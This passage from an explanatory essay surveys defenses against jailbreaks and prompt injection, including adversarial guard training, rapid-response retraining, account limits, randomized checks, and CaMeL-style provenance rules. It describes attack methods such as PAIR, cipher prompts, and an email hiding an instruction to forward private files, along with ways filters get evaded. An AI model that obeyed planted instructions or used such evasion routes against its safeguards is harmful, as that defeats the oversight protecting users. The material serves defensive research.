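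On 1,725 test prompts, the best resulting guard cut the attack success rate from 36.0% to 4.6%. WildGuard, a published guard of similar size, cut it to 8.9%, and a guard trained only on fixed data cut it to 9.2%. The new guard raised refusals of safe prompts from 2.1% to 3.8%.

The training also produced stronger attackers. Their success rate against WildGuard, which was not used in the training, rose from 12.4% to 27.8%. The same prompts succeeded against the new guard 9.3% of the time. The defense therefore created attackers that are more dangerous to other people's systems. This does little harm if the developer keeps the attacking models private, but releasing or leaking them would help other attackers.

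The 4.6% comes from a fixed set of prompts, so it does not show how well the finished guard would resist new attacks designed to beat it. The training also depended on an automated judge of harm, so the attacker and defender both inherit whatever it misses. One side can also become so much stronger that the other stops learning, so *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains its attacker separately first to keep the defender from dominating.

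### Responding quickly to new jailbreaks

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) assumes that some jailbreaks will always get through. In its approach, a company watches for successful jailbreaks and blocks similar prompts as soon as possible, instead of trying to stop every jailbreak in advance.

They simulated this with six kinds of attack, including PAIR, many-shot prompts and ciphers. The defender saw one successful example of each. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at other harmful requests, and the defender retrained a guard classifier on them along with harmless prompts. This cut the success rate of the same attacks by 99.6%, and of variants the defender had not seen, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher, by 93.6%. With only the original examples, attacks of both sorts succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% with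 the imitations.

In another version of the defense, a language model wrote search patterns that matched the text of the observed attacks. With one example of each attack, these patterns cut the success rate of the same attacks more than fifteenfold, but they did noticeably worse on the variants. This is probably because the patterns captured how the examples looked, while the retrained guard learned something more general.

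Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, so nobody designed attacks to beat the retrained guard. They warn that attackers who know how a company responds might design attacks to get around that response. The company also has to notice the first successful attack. In the simulation, the defender could always identify a harmful answer afterward, but this is harder with real traffic.

Rapid response suits harms that build up over many requests, such as a spam campaign. It is a poor main defense if a single answer could cause serious harm, because someone gets that answer before the patch exists. It should hurt people who copy jailbreaks more than those who invent them, since a copied prompt may stop working before it spreads far. Inventors still have a reason to look for a new attack after every patch, as spammers did.

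### Limiting attempts and banning accounts

Most automated attacks improve by trial and error, so a company can also limit how much an attacker learns. A detector's confidence score shows whether a failed prompt came close to passing, so the company can withhold that score and return the same refusal every time. The attacker can still learn from the refusals, but more slowly.

Limits on attempts are most useful when another defense already makes success rare. If Anthropic had banned each tester's account after 100 queries, finding the one serious vulnerability in its final system would have taken about 2,000 accounts. A standard PAIR attack on an unguarded model would need only one account per harmful request.

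Making a prompt more fluent doesn't erase an account's history. But attackers can spread their work over several accounts, or practice on an open-weight model and send only finished prompts. Bans also affect some harmless users whose normal work resembles an attack, and stricter identity checks reduce everyone's privacy.

### Secrecy, randomness and delay

Some defenses depend on information that the attacker is not supposed to have. MELON, a defense against prompt injection, runs an AI agent twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with a request to summarize what the agent's tools returned. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, planted text probably caused it.

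Nasr and colleagues broke the MELON defense 76% of the time using a search that had no information about it. With a full description of MELON, the search succeeded 95% of the time. Keeping the defense secret therefore lowered the success rate by about 19 percentage points in this test, but the defense still failed most of the time.

Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy tends not to last because information about a classifier can leak and outsiders can often infer how it works from its decisions.

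A company can make such inferences harder by choosing at random which check to run on each prompt. But randomness helps much less if the attacker can retry. If a prompt gets past the randomly chosen check with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a defense picks one of four checks at random on each try, with equal probability, a prompt that passes only one of them gets through 25% of the time on the first try, 44% of the time within two tries and 94% within ten. Randomization therefore works best when the defender also limits attempts.

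Delayed enforcement means recording a suspicious prompt now and banning the account later, so that the attacker can't tell which prompt led to the ban. This slows the attacker's learning, but the service may answer the request in the meantime. That could be acceptable for spam or minor abuse but not for weapon instructions. For those, a company can refuse immediately and delay only the ban, although this hides less from the attacker. None of the experiments above measured delayed enforcement, so the case for it rests on this reasoning.

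### Restricting what planted text can do

All of these defenses still have to recognize an attack or an attacker. For prompt injection, a developer can instead limit what planted text can cause, even if no one recognizes it.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides an agent's work between two language models. One reads the user's request and writes a short program for the task before it sees any outside text. The other reads emails and web pages but can't use tools. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that CaMeL uses this information to decide whether to allow each tool call.

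Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize an email, and the email contains a hidden instruction to forward private files. The program has no step for forwarding files, so the instruction can't trigger one. If the task does involve sending files, a rule can forbid sending them to an address that came from an untrusted email. Fluent wording doesn't help the attacker in either case, because these rules depend on where the data came from, not how it is written.

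CaMeL appears to depend heavily on its rules to stop attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new tests in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded when the rules were off. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer of users' tasks.

Part of the difficulty is that the first model must plan for data it has not seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that, to work reasonably well, CaMeL needed full descriptions of what each tool returns. A developer can write these with modest effort, once for each set of tools. CaMeL's plans also use a restricted form of the programming language Python, and some of its features make it hard to prove that data can't leak.

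*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a related system that keeps private data outside the agent and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary instead. A separate program carries out an action only if it exactly matches the request that the rules approved, so changing an email's recipient after approval cancels the message. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.64% of the time, down from 31.48% with no defense, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. If the rules are too loose, the system will still carry out harmful actions that they allow.

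These designs have particular trouble when the user tells the agent to follow instructions in a document, because planted instructions then look the same as the ones the user wanted. *The LLMbda Calculus* points out that four independently built systems had trouble with the same few cases, including a payment requested by a document, and suggests that this is a limit of the whole approach.

Designs like CaMeL best fit the principle at the start of this section, because they force the attacker to give up the harmful action itself. But they are little use against someone who asks a chatbot for weapon instructions, because the answer itself is harmful and the request comes from the user, whose instructions the system is built to trust.

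### Why keep a filter that attackers can beat?

An artifact-based filter is a poor last line of defense but can be a useful extra one. A perplexity check takes very little compute and stops people who paste in an old attack without understanding it, who may be a large share of attackers. Nasr and colleagues, who broke every detector they tested, still consider detectors useful for blocking some unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks.

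The drawbacks are much smaller if the filter sends a strange prompt for closer checking instead of refusing it. A false alarm then uses some computing time but doesn't turn away someone who writes in Finnish or pastes in an error log. An attacker also learns less, because strange text no longer leads to a refusal by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues' system already works this way, with a different kind of first check. That check sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that uses more compute. On a service with a million exchanges a day, that is 55,000, far too many to refuse. A perplexity filter that flagged another 1% would add at most 10,000, increasing the second classifier's work by up to 18%.

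The filter should only flag additional requests for a closer look, never exempt a request that would otherwise get one. If only strange prompts went to the compute-heavy classifier, a fluent attack would avoid both checks, and attackers would have a strong reason to write fluently. Using the filter to decide which prompts skip the classifier comes closest to the danger that critics of artifact-based defenses describe.

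Tong and colleagues' results also support keeping weaker signals alongside stronger ones. When their attack on PDFRate hid the conserved features, the detector that also used other features still worked. Each of those other features may have been easy to change, but the attack had not changed them all.

### When attackers have moved on

A filter that no longer catches anything may still be why nobody uses the old attack. Removing it would let attackers use that attack again without extra work, much as the simulated spammers in Dalvi and colleagues' model went back to old words once the filter stopped penalizing them. With the filter in place, an attacker has to find a prompt that passes both the old check and the new one.

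However, false alarms add up as old filters accumulate. Ten filters that each flag a different 0.1% of harmless prompts will together flag 1%. A company can check which filters it still needs by replaying old attacks with each filter switched off in turn. If newer defenses stop all the attacks, the old filter adds little, and the company can remove it or use it only to decide which prompts deserve a closer look. The number of attacks a filter caught last month is a much worse guide, because it leaves out the people the filter deterred.

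### Does publishing a defense help attackers?

Publishing a defense can speed up attacks on it, as AutoDAN shows. But PAIR also produced readable prompts in the same month, for mostly unrelated reasons, so keeping the filters secret would probably not have delayed such attacks much. Secrecy would also have let companies rely on a filter whose weakness nobody had examined publicly.

Nasr and colleagues similarly argue for publishing attacks because, without strong public tests, developers will deploy defenses that only appear to work. They also recommend that companies give human testers the details of every defense in the system, so that the results don't depend on secrecy.

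Hardt and colleagues are less categorical. They hope to build classifiers that work under public scrutiny but accept that some may need secrecy to perform well. A sensible test is to measure a defense against attackers who know how it works and against attackers who don't, as Nasr and colleagues did with MELON. The gap between the two results shows how much the defense would weaken if its workings became public.

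A company can publish its general method and test results while keeping some details private. An attacker who knew the exact threshold of a perplexity filter or the search patterns in the latest patch would know what to change, and one with a downloadable copy of a classifier could practice against it privately without limit, as malware authors did with antivirus scanners. Knowing that a company judges answers for harm helps an attacker much less, because the attacker still has to get the harmful information past the classifier.
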